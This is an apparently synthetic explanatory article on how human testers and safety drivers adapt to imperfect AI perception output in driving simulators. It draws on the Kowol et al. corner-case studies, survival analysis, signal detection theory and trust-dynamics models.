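# How Human Testers Adapt to Imperfect AI Outputs in Safety-Critical Evaluation

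## Human testers and the errors they are meant to reveal

Developers test some AI systems by observing how people respond to their output. A driver may steer by a neural network's picture of the road, or supervise a self-driving car and take over when it makes a mistake. A doctor may read a scan with an AI's suggestion beside it. Engineers treat the person's actions, such as taking over, braking suddenly or rejecting a suggestion, as evidence about the AI. Here, a *tester* is anyone whose reactions to an AI's output are used in this way.

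The method works only if testers react to the same error in roughly the same way at the end of the test as at the start, and people often don't. They learn which alarms turn out not to matter, and they check a machine less often when it is usually right. Some become so good at correcting for a known fault that the correction no longer shows. *Adaptation* means a change of this kind in a tester's behaviour that comes from repeated exposure to the AI output, not from any change in the AI.

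### Why use people at all

Software can score many AI outputs without human help. In semantic segmentation, for example, a neural network labels every pixel of a camera image as road, car, pedestrian and so on. The usual score is intersection over union (IoU). For each class, it divides the number of pixels that both the network and the correct labelling assign to the class by the number that at least one of them assigns to it. A perfect labelling scores 1, and averaging over the classes gives a score for the whole network. The score does not depend on where the car is heading. A ragged outline around a parked van can mislabel as many pixels as missing a child who is stepping off the kerb some way ahead, though only the second error is likely to kill someone.

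Human drivers respond to what seems dangerous, reacting to a child, for example, while ignoring a van. *A-Eye* (Kowol, Bracke and Gottschalk, 2022) used this sense of danger to compare three versions of one segmentation network in a driving simulator. On ordinary scenes, the three had almost the same mean IoU (0.761, 0.755 and 0.752), with the version trained on extra dangerous scenes scoring lowest. Yet when people drove using the networks' output, that version covered an average of 13.8 km between *interventions*, the moments when a second person had to take over, compared with 7.7 and 7.5 km for the other two. The size of this gap is uncertain because the test had only two drivers and 45 interventions, and the distances varied widely.

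On 21 scenes in which a person had intervened, the version with the extra dangerous scenes had the highest pixel score. A pixel score can therefore reflect dangerous errors once someone has picked out the dangerous scenes, as the testers had done here. Such scenes are called *corner cases*: rare, safety-critical situations that the AI handles badly. In this simulator, an intervention marks a scene as a corner case.

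### Three testing arrangements

In the simulator that Kowol and colleagues built, a *semantic driver* steers while seeing only the network's labelled picture, and a *safety driver* watches the original scene and takes over when it becomes dangerous. The simulator saves the three seconds of driving before each takeover. If the network fails to label a pedestrian, the semantic driver cannot see that pedestrian. A phantom pedestrian, one the network has labelled where nobody is present, looks much like a real one until later frames reveal the error. Any doubt about a detection therefore has to come from experience with earlier detections. If the semantic driver brakes for a phantom, the scene is not saved unless the safety driver also takes over.

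A person supervising a self-driving car sees the road and the car's behaviour, but often not what the AI has detected. Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, had 45 people supervise a simulated car that steered, accelerated and braked by itself through a city. The instrument panel showed little beyond speeds and whether the automation was on. When the car approached a pedestrian, the main sign that it had detected her was that it slowed down. The researchers recorded where participants looked, when they intervened and how much they said they trusted the system.

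They also distinguished system limits from system failures. At a system limit, the car gave a message and a sound four seconds before handing over control. In a system failure, the car did the wrong thing without warning while the display still showed the automation as active. A human supervisor matters most for silent failures, since software can log announced handovers by itself.

The study examined its laboratory participants rather than the automation, but a professional safety driver in a prototype car has the same job, and some Tesla customers have a similar one. *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* (Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 103 Tesla drivers, most of whom had access to FSD Beta, an unfinished system for city streets. Tesla's instructions warned that it "may do the wrong thing at the worst time".

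**Deciding with AI advice.** The person now has both the evidence and the AI's opinion of it, and their decision is recorded. This happens when a radiologist reads an image that an AI has marked. In *Lessons in Cooperation* (2024), drivers in a simulator received advice in real time and could follow or ignore it. In the later trials, some had settled on simple rules. One always checked the distance to the car ahead before acting. Another ignored all advice above 20 mph because they felt unable to control the car at higher speeds. If the experimenters had only counted how often people followed the advice, the second driver's refusals would have looked like a judgement on the advice's quality, when they mostly reflected the driver's comfort at the wheel. A record of decisions leaves out the reasons for them. The person deciding also usually cannot see the AI's reasons.

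### Errors and reactions

An AI makes a *false alarm* when it reports something that is not there, such as a phantom pedestrian, and a *miss* when it fails to report something that is. Which of these errors a tester can catch depends on what the tester sees. The semantic driver is shown every false alarm on the screen but cannot perceive a miss. The safety driver can catch a miss, for example when the car is heading for a person in plain sight, but may never learn of a false alarm unless the car brakes for no visible reason.

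A tester's response depends on their *response criterion*, the amount of evidence they need before reacting. A driver with a low criterion brakes at a few pedestrian-coloured pixels, while one with a high criterion waits until the shape has lasted for several frames. Waiting reduces pointless stops but delays some necessary ones, so the sensible criterion depends on how often detections are true and how serious each kind of mistake is.

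*Complacency* is reduced checking of an automated system that has usually been right. Definitions differ on whether it is a state of mind or a behaviour. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2026), in *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use*, cite a 1976 definition that includes self-satisfaction and an unjustified assumption that the system is working. Nordhoff and colleagues use the word for the failure to monitor itself. The behavioural sense is more useful for testing because an eye tracker can count glances at the road. The evidence that people look less is fairly broad, though it concerns drivers in general, not testers. The Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), a British government review of 59 studies, concluded that drivers monitor less when the car controls both steering and speed than when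 they drive themselves.

*Automation bias* is following an automated output despite available evidence against it. A supervisor with automation bias looks at the road, sees something that contradicts the machine, and follows the machine anyway, whereas a complacent supervisor does not look. The semantic driver can hardly show automation bias, because the driver has almost no evidence other than the automated output. Automation bias can occur in the advice arrangement, but it is hard to distinguish from complacency there, since either could lead to a wrong decision that agrees with the AI. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025), a review of 52 papers on people working with automation, found that people tend not to thoroughly examine the information that automation presents, and that they sometimes misread it.

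A *concealed error* is an AI error that leaves no trace in the test record because the tester ignored it or compensated for it. For example, a semantic driver may steer calmly through a phantom, or a safety driver who knows that the car drifts at a certain exit may hold the wheel a little more firmly there. Both are driving well, but the fault remains in the software and engineers can't learn of it from the record.

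### "Behavioural adaptation" in traffic research

Road safety researchers studied a version of this problem long before neural networks drove cars. A safety improvement can save fewer lives than its designers expect if road users change their behaviour in response. In September 1987 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) assigned an expert group to study the question. The group's report, *Behavioural Adaptations to Changes in the Road Transport System* (1990), covered roads, vehicles, education and enforcement. It defines behavioural adaptation as behaviours that may follow a change to the system of roads, vehicles and users and that "were not intended by the initiators of the change". Researchers still use this definition, which Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios reproduce.

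Their standard example is the anti-lock brake. A 1997 study by Sagberg and colleagues found that drivers who had it followed the car in front more closely, using up some of the safety margin it provided. Such effects don't always appear. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios review studies of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance to the car ahead. Some of these studies found slower reactions to hazards, while one found no significant change in speed or following distance. Mbelekani and Yang (2023), in *Long-term behavioural adaptation and learning curve of humans interacting with AVs*, stress that unintended changes in behaviour can make driving safer or more dangerous.

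The definition applies fairly well to testing. The initiators are the people who run the test. They want errors to be revealed, and the unintended behaviour is that testers stop revealing them. But in the OECD's definition, adaptation follows a change to the road system, such as a new brake, whereas a tester can adapt to an AI that stays the same.

Testers also see a different mix of errors than ordinary drivers do. Sullivan, Flannagan and colleagues (2016), in *Literature Review of Behavioral Adaptations to Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, point out that drivers have trouble noticing and understanding limits that a system rarely reaches. Testers, however, may see failures all day. Kowol and colleagues deliberately stopped training their network early so that it would make more mistakes. Ordinary drivers tend to learn that the system works and grow complacent, while testers with a poor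 network are more likely to learn that a certain kind of detection is uninformative. Most of the literature is about ordinary drivers, so applying its findings to testers requires some care.

### Practice, fatigue and boredom

Reactions to an AI's errors can also change for reasons that have little to do with those errors. The most obvious is practice. Mbelekani and Yang give the usual curve, the "power law of practice":

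P(N) = a + b · N^(−c)

Here P is performance on trial N, a is the level at which it settles, b is the difference between performance on the first trial and that level, and c is the rate of learning. If P counts sudden brakings per drive, with a = 2, b = 8 and c = 1, the count is 10 on the first drive, 6 on the second and 3.6 on the fifth. These numbers are invented, but the shape of the curve is common. In the studies Mbelekani and Yang cite, drivers' understanding of adaptive cruise control and trust in it were stable by the fifth use, and their behaviour with a more automated system was stable by the second.

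Kowol and colleagues report that semantic drivers made fewer driving errors and braked suddenly less often after a period of familiarisation. The drivers may have been getting used to the pedals or learning that flickering pedestrians are never real, and probably both. Skill with the pedals should carry over to another network, but a habit of ignoring one network's phantoms is useful only if the next network produces similar ones. The decline alone is not enough to show which kind of learning occurred, and Mbelekani and Yang describe behavioural adaptation as a learning process too.

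Fatigue can also lower the number of recorded errors. Nkusi and colleagues note that long passive monitoring reduces vigilance. A tired safety driver intervenes late or not at all. Unfinished automation may be especially tiring to watch. Of the 103 Tesla drivers Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed, 25 described a higher workload with FSD Beta, whereas 73 described a lower one with Autopilot, Tesla's more mature system. Rest between drives helps distinguish fatigue from adaptation. Nkusi and colleagues left a gap of one or two days, which they chose with forgetting in mind, but a change in behaviour that persists across the gap is also unlikely to be caused by tiredness from the previous drive.

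Boredom is less predictable, because it can raise or lower the count. A bored tester may stop paying attention and let errors pass, or may intervene just to have something to do. Kowol and colleagues expected such interventions often enough to include boredom among the four causes that operators chose from after each intervention. Vu and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment in which people felt that they contributed too little when the automation was far more capable than they were. People in that position may intervene more than the task requires. If such interventions are common early in a test and then become rare, the AI will appear to have improved.

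### Filtering and under-reporting

Filtering differs from under-reporting, in which a tester knows that an error occurred but leaves it out of the record, perhaps to finish a run on time or to please an employer. A tester who filters has stopped treating the error as an event and is not being dishonest. Kowol and colleagues explain that their drivers had learned from earlier frames that no object was there. They write that the drivers learned to "hide" these false detections, a word that suggests deceit in English but does not mean it here.

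Under-reporting differs from filtering because it involves an intention to falsify the record, though filtering can also be conscious. One driver in *Lessons in Cooperation* admitted to "gaming the system a little bit" by disregarding advice in the expectation that it would soon change. This was a deliberate strategy, but the driver told the researchers about it. Stricter reporting rules might deter a tester who leaves things out on purpose, but they will do little to change the reports of one who sincerely has nothing to report.

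Suppose a safety driver takes over twelve times in the first week of a test and five times in the third, and the engineers updated the software in between. Takeovers could have fallen because the AI improved, or because the driver had learned which of the car's hesitations to wait out or had begun to look at the road less. A fall in recorded errors during a test therefore doesn't show, by itself, whether the AI improved or the tester changed.

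## A simulator test in which drivers learned to ignore a network's errors

Kowol and colleagues attribute the fall in driving errors and sudden braking in their simulator partly to their two drivers having learned to ignore some of the network's errors. Both drivers were testers, since the researchers used their reactions first to find faults in a network and then to compare several networks. The case is therefore unusually direct evidence that testers adapt. But the project was about improving networks, and the observation takes up only a few sentences.

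### How the simulator worked

The streets, cars and pedestrians come from CARLA, an open-source program for developing and testing self-driving cars. The network labels each pixel of CARLA's camera image, then additional software colours the pixels by label and shows the result on the semantic driver's screen. The safety driver has a second steering wheel and set of pedals.

The system has to produce images fast enough for someone to drive by them. Kowol (2023), in *Improving Neural Networks for Automated Driving using Corner Cases and Sensorfusion*, a doctoral dissertation on the project, reports that the first attempt used a large network and produced about one image a second. Kowol wanted at least 24, the frame rate of cinema film, and reached this rate with a smaller network called Fast-SCNN, a lower resolution and faster code. Spreading the picture over three monitors reduced the rate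 to 11 images a second, so the semantic driver had only one monitor during the tests and therefore a narrow view. A car coming from the side could surprise the driver even if the network was able to recognise it.

The labels also leave out information that a driver needs. A pixel labeled "traffic light" doesn't show whether the light is red, so the researchers displayed the light's current phase and the car's speed in a corner of the screen.

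The researchers trained the network on 5,100 images of driving in good weather and stopped after 5 epochs, or passes through all the images. The networks they compared later were trained for 200. The network recognised the road and nearby road users but was poor at recognising distant objects.

The researchers told the drivers to obey the traffic rules and stay below 50 km/h. The safety driver's controls always took priority over the semantic driver's. At first the software counted even tiny movements of the safety driver's wheel as interventions, so Kowol added a delay of milliseconds before an input counted. An intervention ended the run, and the simulator saved three seconds of images at 10 frames a second. The two operators then chose one of four labels: an overlooked pedestrian, an overlooked vehicle, a broken traffic rule, or an intervention out of boredom. They could also add a comment.

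These labels describe an event but not its cause. "Overlooked pedestrian" could mean that the network failed to label the pedestrian, or that it showed the pedestrian as a small patch of colour that the semantic driver took for a phantom. In the second case, the drivers' adaptation to the network's errors would have caused the recorded error.

Some of the events the pair recorded had little to do with the network's perception. Kowol describes one in which an oncoming car took a bend too fast and crossed into the test car's lane while the test car was obeying the rules. In another, the test car turned the wrong way into a one-way street because the driver missed the sign. A labelled picture can show that a sign is there but not what is on it, so even a flawless network might have led to the same mistake.

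### Retraining on the recorded scenes

In the first driving campaign, the safety driver intervened every 3.34 km on average. Kowol and colleagues compare this with about 67,600 km between accidents for real autonomous vehicles, but accidents are much rarer than interventions, so the two numbers aren't really comparable. The campaign did produce many dangerous scenes in a short time, as the researchers wanted.

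It also gave the drivers plenty of practice with the network's errors. The average speed in the second campaign was about 18 km/h, so 3.34 km took about 11 minutes. The drivers also encountered any phantoms that didn't lead to an intervention.

The researchers selected 50 corner cases involving pedestrians, which gave them 1,500 images. They replaced 1,500 images in the original training set with these and trained a new network from scratch. Since the new images contained many pedestrians, any improvement might have come from showing the network more pedestrians. To check this, the researchers made another training set that had about as many pedestrian pixels as the corner-case set but no corner cases.

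On 21 new corner cases, the IoU for pedestrians was 0.460 with the original training set, 0.540 with extra pedestrians and 0.568 with corner cases. About three quarters of the gain came with extra pedestrians alone. The paper's reported gain from corner cases, 2.19%, matches the change in the average over all classes (from 0.695 to 0.717), not the change for pedestrians. On ordinary scenes, the network trained with extra pedestrians recognised pedestrians slightly better than the one trained with corner cases, with an IoU of 0.559 against 0.538. All these figures are averages over five training runs.

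The training scenes and the 21 test scenes both came from interventions, so a phantom that the semantic driver ignored entered neither set. Retraining couldn't correct such an error, and the score on the corner cases couldn't show that it was still there. This would be true even if the drivers had never changed, since many false alarms are harmless from the start. But each additional kind of phantom that the drivers learned to ignore would have added to the errors the method couldn't find.

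### Driving with the three retrained networks

In the second campaign, the same two people drove with all three networks under the same conditions as before. They didn't know which data each network had been trained on.

| Training data | Distance | Time | Interventions | Mean distance to an intervention (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scenes | 121.3 km | 411 min | 13 | 7.7 km (14.3 km) |
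| Extra pedestrians | 163.1 km | 500 min | 21 | 7.5 km (10.5 km) |
| Corner cases | 153.4 km | 528 min | 11 | 13.8 km (8.7 km) |

Kowol and colleagues conclude that including corner cases in the training data makes new ones less frequent. But for the network trained on the original scenes, the standard deviation of the stretches between corner cases is nearly twice the mean, so many stretches must have been short and some very long. This could be because some maps were easier than others, or because the drivers were getting better at the task.

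In the first row, thirteen interventions at an average of 7.7 km account for about 100 km, but the pair drove 121 km. The remaining 21 km were probably driving that ended without an intervention, which the mean leaves out. If so, the mean makes this network look worse than it was.

### The weather study

In *survAIval*, Kowol, Bracke and Gottschalk (2023) used survival analysis, which keeps such stretches. The method comes from fields such as medicine, where researchers want to know how long patients live but some patients are still alive when the study ends. An observation is *censored* if it ends before the event of interest occurs. If a patient is still alive when a five-year study ends, researchers know only that the patient survived at least five years, which is less informative than an exact figure but much better than nothing.

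Here the "lifespan" is the time from the start of a drive to an intervention. A drive with no intervention ended at 600 seconds and counted as censored. The researchers wanted to know whether a network trained on several kinds of weather could compete with specialists for each kind. They began with a baseline network trained only on clear weather. They then trained it further to make three "expert" networks, one each for rain, fog and night scenes, and one "universal" network for all three. The baseline and universal networks each drove for 120 minutes in every condition, and each expert drove for 120 minutes in its own. The pair made 160 drives covering 407 km, and 48 ended in an intervention.

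| Network | Clear | Rain | Fog | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4 | 5 | 13 | 17 |
| Universal | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Expert for that weather | not driven | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The simplest summary is the share of drives still running after a given time, calculated with the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method that allows for censoring. For the baseline network, this share was 63% after five minutes and 43% after ten. The exact percentages are consistent with 68 drives, of which 25 ended in the first five minutes and 14 in the next five.

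To separate the effect of the weather from that of the network, Kowol and colleagues fitted a Cox model, which has the form

h(t, Z) = h₀(t) · exp(β₁Z₁ + β₂Z₂ + … + β₅Z₅)

The hazard h is the rate at which interventions occur at time t among the drives still running. The baseline hazard h₀ depends only on the time since the drive began. The five Z values are the strength of the rain, the strength of the fog, whether it was night, whether the network was an expert and whether it was the universal one. For each Z, exp(β) is a *hazard ratio*, the factor that multiplies the hazard when that Z goes up by one and the others stay the same.

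The hazard ratio for the universal network was 0.17 (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.38), meaning that the estimated risk of an intervention at any moment was 83% lower than with the baseline network in the same weather. Reductions between 62% and 92% are reasonably compatible with the data. The ratio for the experts was 0.02 (0.00 to 0.17), but this estimate is based on a single intervention in six hours of driving, compared with seven for the universal network in the same three kinds of weather. Night multiplied the estimated risk by 5.83, but the interval runs from 2.23 to 15.22, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

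Rain and fog both had a ratio of 1.01, with intervals of 0.99 to 1.02 for rain and 1.00 to 1.02 for fog. A ratio this close to 1 can still mean a large effect, because the researchers entered rain and fog as strengths on a scale up to 100, whereas they entered night as yes or no. The 1.01 is the effect of one step on that scale. A hundred steps multiply the risk by about 2.7, though with rounding the figure could be well above or below that. The raw counts for the baseline network, 13 interventions in fog and 4 in clear weather, also suggest that fog mattered.

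In fog, the baseline network hardly recognised pedestrians at all (its IoU for them was 0.024), yet two hours of driving led to only 13 interventions. Most of its failures to label a pedestrian did not lead to an intervention. Perhaps few pedestrians got in the way. The semantic driver may also have slowed down after seeing how bad the picture was, but the researchers don't report speeds for each condition, so there's no way to tell.

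### Which errors did the drivers ignore?

Kowol and colleagues give two different accounts of how drivers adapted in the first campaign. In their 2022 paper, they write that the drivers learned to "hide" false alarms, in which the network labelled small areas as vehicles or pedestrians. Their 2023 account is about misses instead, and says that the drivers "may have hidden situations where objects were not detected by the system".

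The earlier version makes sense as a description of the semantic driver's job. A phantom's small size and sudden appearance suggest to the driver that it isn't real. Someone who has braked for many such patches without finding anything might well stop braking for them.

Both clues are imperfect, however. This network was poor at distant objects, so a real pedestrian far away could also have appeared as a small, unsteady patch. Waiting to see whether the patch persists also takes time. If a driver waited for ten frames at 24 frames a second, about 0.4 seconds would pass, in which a car at 50 km/h travels almost six metres. Nobody measured how long the drivers actually waited.

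The later version is harder to understand, because the semantic driver cannot choose to ignore a pedestrian who isn't on the screen. It might be a careless paraphrase of the first version, but it could also describe something real. The operators labelled each event together after an intervention, so the semantic driver could find out that the network had missed someone. A driver who found this out often enough might start to slow down at crossings whatever the screen showed. The network would still miss pedestrians, but the car would be going slowly enough that the safety driver wouldn't intervene, and the misses wouldn't appear in the test record. Engineers would have more reason to worry about this than about ignored phantoms, because a car driving itself on the same network's output wouldn't slow down at crossings where the network had missed a pedestrian.

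The dissertation supports the first version. In a passage that otherwise closely follows the 2022 paper, Kowol writes that the drivers "learned to ignore such situations", again because the previous frames had shown no object. The sentence about undetected objects does not appear in the chapters based on the two papers. Kowol was the main writer of both papers and ran the experiments, so this wording is good evidence of what the researchers meant. It also helps explain the odd word "hide". The team worked in Germany, and "hide" may be a literal translation of *ausblenden*, which can mean hiding something on a screen or shutting it out of one's mind, though none of the three texts mentions a German original.

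So the researchers most likely meant that the drivers stopped reacting to false alarms. It is less certain that this happened in the way they describe, because they did not measure it. They don't define sudden braking or report how often it happened, early or late. They also don't report how many phantoms appeared or how many the drivers ignored. They explain the change by what the drivers had concluded from experience, but they did not use interviews or questionnaires to check this. The simulator could have provided at least the braking data, because CARLA can record the position of every road user frame by frame, and Kowol used this function to replay scenes.

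It is unclear when the change took place. According to the dissertation, both drivers had time to get used to the equipment and to CARLA before the first campaign, so that they would make fewer driving errors. If braking declined mainly in this practice period, the drivers had already adapted when the campaign began, and the record would show no decline. If braking kept declining during the campaign, the same network would have appeared safer towards the end. The phrase "over time" fits the second possibility slightly better, but it could cover both.

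### Could the design tell a changed driver from a better network?

The design has some strengths. The two people split their time equally between the roles, so a difference in skill between them should not have favoured one role throughout. Using the same pair in the first two campaigns also avoided differences between groups of drivers. The pair didn't know how each network had learned, so they couldn't easily favour the one the researchers hoped would win.

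None of this prevents adaptation, because a driver who doesn't know a network's training data can still learn its typical errors. The semantic driver had hours of labelled pictures to learn from, with 24 hours of driving in the second campaign alone. The blinding in the weather study was also incomplete. Kowol and colleagues write that the drivers did not know what weather they were driving in, but the safety driver saw the original image and could tell when it was foggy or dark. Darkness may have changed how early the safety driver intervened, so the hazard ratio for night could partly reflect the safety driver's eyesight or nervousness.

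Keeping the same pair also had a disadvantage. Kowol thanks two student assistants for all the corner cases, and the acknowledgements in both papers name the same two people, so they probably drove in all three campaigns. They would have come to know the maps, which could help a semantic driver steer through a bad picture, and they would have come to know each other's habits. A safety driver who has learned that the partner always brakes late, but does brake, can wait a little longer before taking over. Swapping roles makes drivers more likely to learn these habits, because each has done both jobs.

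The main gap is that the researchers do not report the order of the drives for either comparison. If the pair drove with the original network first and the corner-case network last, hours of extra practice could account for some of the difference between 7.7 and 13.8 km. In the opposite order, practice would have favored the original network, and the corner-case network's real advantage would be larger than it appears. If the networks alternated from drive to drive, the problem would mostly disappear.

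The Cox model does not solve this. Its clock restarts with every drive, so h₀ can capture a driver tiring or settling in over ten minutes, but not improving between the first drive and the hundredth. None of the five Z values represents the driver or the amount of earlier exposure. If the pair happened to drive with the universal network later than with the baseline one, anything they learned in between would appear as an effect of the network. The model also treats the 160 drives as independent, although the same two people drove all of them, which probably makes the confidence intervals too narrow.

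Two networks with nearly the same pixel scores on ordinary clear scenes allow a rough comparison between the campaigns. The network with the original scenes in the second campaign had a mean IoU of 0.761, and the baseline network in the weather study had 0.759. The first led to 13 interventions in 411 minutes, or one every 32 minutes, and the second led to 4 in 120 minutes of clear weather, or one every 30. If the drivers had kept learning to avoid interventions, the later rate should have been lower, but it wasn't. However, the maps partly differed, and four interventions are very few. Even if the true rate had halved, four or more would occur by chance about one time in eight.

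### Plans to study the drivers

Kowol and colleagues seem to have been aware that the drivers needed more study. In the 2022 paper, they planned to develop measures of the drivers' latency, attention and interventions out of boredom, to look into personal factors such as anxiety, and to vary the weather. The 2023 paper follows up on the weather but contains none of the driver measurements, and neither paper reports how many interventions the operators attributed to boredom.

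Kowol later suggested moving the experiment to a real driving-school car with two sets of controls. The semantic driver would see the network's output through virtual-reality glasses, and the safety driver would act as the instructor, at first on closed ground and at low speed. Ignoring small patches would then be physically risky, which might make drivers more wary of getting into the habit. But if the semantic driver dismissed a real pedestrian as a network error, only the safety driver could prevent a collision.

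A later study of a different kind of simulator test, *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?* (2024), suggests that a tester's role affects their judgment even without long exposure. Participants considered simulated tests of self-driving cars safer when they could control the car's speed. They were in a laboratory and did not drive by a network's output. If the same effect occurs in Kowol's simulator, the semantic driver, who has the pedals, would tend to find a scene safer than the safety driver does, and the pair's threshold for an intervention would depend partly on which person had which role.

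## Why a tester's reactions should shift

Signal detection theory describes how to make yes-or-no decisions from uncertain evidence. The drivers in the study by Kowol and colleagues learned to ignore small patches, and the theory can show when this makes sense and what its drawbacks are. Engineers developed the theory in the 1950s to pick out signals in noisy communication channels. Psychologists later used it to study perception, and researchers now apply it to baggage screeners and to doctors who read scans.

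### Sensitivity and the response criterion

Suppose a blob in the colour for pedestrians appears on the semantic driver's screen. The driver can judge it by its size, shape and steadiness. The theory combines these cues into one number, x, the strength of the evidence that the blob is a real pedestrian. Real pedestrians produce a higher x than phantoms on average, but the two ranges overlap, so any rule for braking will sometimes be wrong.

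*Sensitivity*, written d′, measures how well the driver can tell pedestrians from phantoms:

d′ = (m₁ − m₀) / σ

Here m₁ is the average evidence from a real pedestrian, m₀ is the average from a phantom, and σ is the standard deviation, which the standard version of the theory assumes is the same for both. If d′ is 0, the driver can only guess. The response criterion, c, is measured in units of σ above the phantom average.

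Textbooks use "false alarm" and "miss" for the observer's own mistakes. Here these terms refer to the AI's errors, so we call it a *needless stop* when a driver brakes for a phantom and a *human miss* when a driver ignores a real pedestrian shown on the screen.

Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, derives the criterion that gives the best result on average:

β = (P₀ / P₁) · (C₀ / C₁)

c = d′/2 + ln(β)/d′

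P₀ is the probability that a blob is a phantom, and P₁ is the probability that it is real. C₀ is the cost of stopping for a phantom compared with driving on, and C₁ is the cost of failing to brake for a real pedestrian compared with braking. The driver should brake when a real pedestrian is at least β times as likely as a phantom to produce the evidence.

Suppose d′ is 2. If phantoms and pedestrians were equally common and both mistakes equally bad, β would be 1 and the best criterion would also be 1, halfway between the two averages. The driver would brake for 84% of pedestrians and 16% of phantoms. If only 5 of every 100 blobs are pedestrians, β rises to 95/5 = 19 and the best criterion to about 2.5. A driver who switches to the new criterion makes fewer than one needless stop per 100 blobs instead of 15, but ignores about two in three pedestrians instead of one in six. The driver has improved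 by this measure, because total mistakes per 100 blobs fall from 16 to 4.

But this assumes that a needless stop is as bad as ignoring a pedestrian. If missing a human is 19 times as bad, β goes back to 1, and the driver should brake as readily as if half the blobs were real. Landy describes the same conflict in airport security, where the rarity of weapons favors a high criterion and the harm from missing one favors a low one. In a simulator, missing a human hurts nobody and needless stops are tedious, so a semantic driver has a reason to adopt a higher criterion than on a real road.

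Needless stops can also fall because sensitivity has improved. An experimenter who knows which blobs were real can estimate both quantities:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −z(F)

H is the share of real pedestrians the driver brakes for, F is the same share for phantoms, and z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A driver might at first brake for 84% of pedestrians and 16% of phantoms, and later for only about 2% of phantoms. If the driver still brakes for 84% of pedestrians, d′ has risen from 2 to about 3, probably because the driver has learned what phantoms look like. If the driver now brakes for only half of the pedestrians, d′ is still about 2 and the criterion has doubled. Phantoms are so much more common than pedestrians that the number of sudden brakings would fall sharply in both cases, although the driver has become more dangerous only in the second.

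### Waiting for another frame

A driver doesn't have to judge a blob the moment it appears. Suppose again that 5 blobs in 100 are real, so the odds that a new blob is real are 5 to 95. Suppose also that a blob is three times as likely to persist into the next frame if it is real. By Bayes' rule, the odds after n further frames are

(5 / 95) · 3ⁿ

The probability that the blob is real is 14% after one frame, 32% after two, and about 59% after three (odds of 135 to 95). A driver who considers braking for nothing and failing to brake for a real object equally bad should therefore brake at the third frame.

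At ten frames a second, three frames take 0.3 seconds, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 4 metres in that time. The delay hardly matters if the blob is 60 metres away. But if braking promptly would have stopped the car just short of a pedestrian, braking 4 metres later means hitting them at roughly 27 km/h, assuming a deceleration of 7 m/s². A careful driver might lift off the accelerator while waiting. That would be safer, but it would be less noticeable in the test record than sudden braking.

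Multiplying by three for each frame is correct only if the frames are independent, meaning that a phantom that has persisted so far is no more likely than any other phantom to persist again, and likewise for real pedestrians. Camera frames are rarely independent. If the network mistakes a signpost for a person, it will probably do so again a tenth of a second later, because the picture has barely changed. In the extreme case, where the later frames only repeat the first, the probability after three frames is still 14% instead of 59%.

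Faster displays make the problem worse because neighbouring frames are even more alike. Waiting therefore filters out flickering phantoms much better than persistent ones. A driver who learns to wait would keep braking for the signpost, and the flickering phantoms would disappear from the braking data.

### How a driver can come to ignore a real pedestrian

The same reasoning can lead a driver to dismiss a pedestrian whom the network has found. Suppose the network shows a blob in 90% of frames for a real pedestrian and in 30% for a phantom, which gives the ratio of three used above. The blob is then missing from 10% of frames for a real pedestrian and 70% for a phantom, so one frame without the blob divides the odds that it is real by seven.

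Suppose a pedestrian is far away and the network labels her in only three of the next five frames. The driver multiplies the odds that she is real by three for each frame with a label and divides them by seven for each frame without one, so the odds change by a factor of 27/49. The probability that she is real falls from 5% to just under 3%. Although the network was right in three of the five frames, watching for longer has made the driver less inclined to brake.

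The 90% is mistaken because the driver learned it from nearby pedestrians, who are easier for the network to recognise. Distant pedestrians flicker much as phantoms do. A driver who had learned to discount flickering blobs would have been at particular risk of this error with a network as poor at distance as Kowol and colleagues' first one.

If the safety driver has to take over, the scene enters the data as dangerous, even though the network labeled the pedestrian. This is partly justified, because a self-driving car's software would also have to decide which detections to act on, and a label that comes and goes is of limited use to it. But the software's threshold for acting may differ from the driver's. An engineer who assumes the network missed the pedestrian may try to fix that, when in fact the driver ignored a correct detection because of the many false alarms.

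### Learning how often the AI is wrong

The ideal driver in these examples already knows how many blobs are real, whereas a tester has to learn it. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, offer a simple model of how trust changes with experience. It keeps two running totals, α for successes and β for failures (a different β from the one above). Each success adds a weight wₛ to α, and each failure adds a weight w_f to β. Predicted trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

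trust = α / (α + β)

Guo and Yang illustrate the model with wₛ = 20 and w_f = 50, so that failures count for more. A person who starts with α = 100 and β = 50 has a trust of 0.67. A success raises it to 0.71, while a failure lowers it to 0.50. After 100 tasks with 90 successes, trust is about 0.78, and one more failure lowers it by less than 0.02. Each new event counts for less because the totals have grown. If adaptation follows this pattern, most of it should happen early, perhaps during the practice drives before recording starts.

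With a system of constant reliability r, trust settles at

r·wₛ / (r·wₛ + (1 − r)·w_f)

With the weights above, trust in a system that is right 90% of the time settles at 0.78. Trust ends up below reliability whenever failures carry more weight than successes. How much more is uncertain. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) cites a meta-analysis estimating that failures have about 1.5 times the effect of successes, which suggests a milder imbalance than 50 to 20.

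Guo and Yang tested the model on laboratory data from 39 people who steered four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' images. The drones' automated threat detection was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, and participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The model received every rating from the first ten trials and every tenth rating after that. Its typical error was 0.072 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. For most participants, failures did affect trust more than successes.

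The model did not fit everyone equally well. Guo and Yang called some participants "oscillators" because their trust kept swinging, and four people reported almost no trust throughout. Two testers could therefore see the same errors and adapt differently. In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) used data from 51 people to fit another model that allows for unequal reactions to good and bad performance. They also grouped participants into clusters, each with its own parameters.

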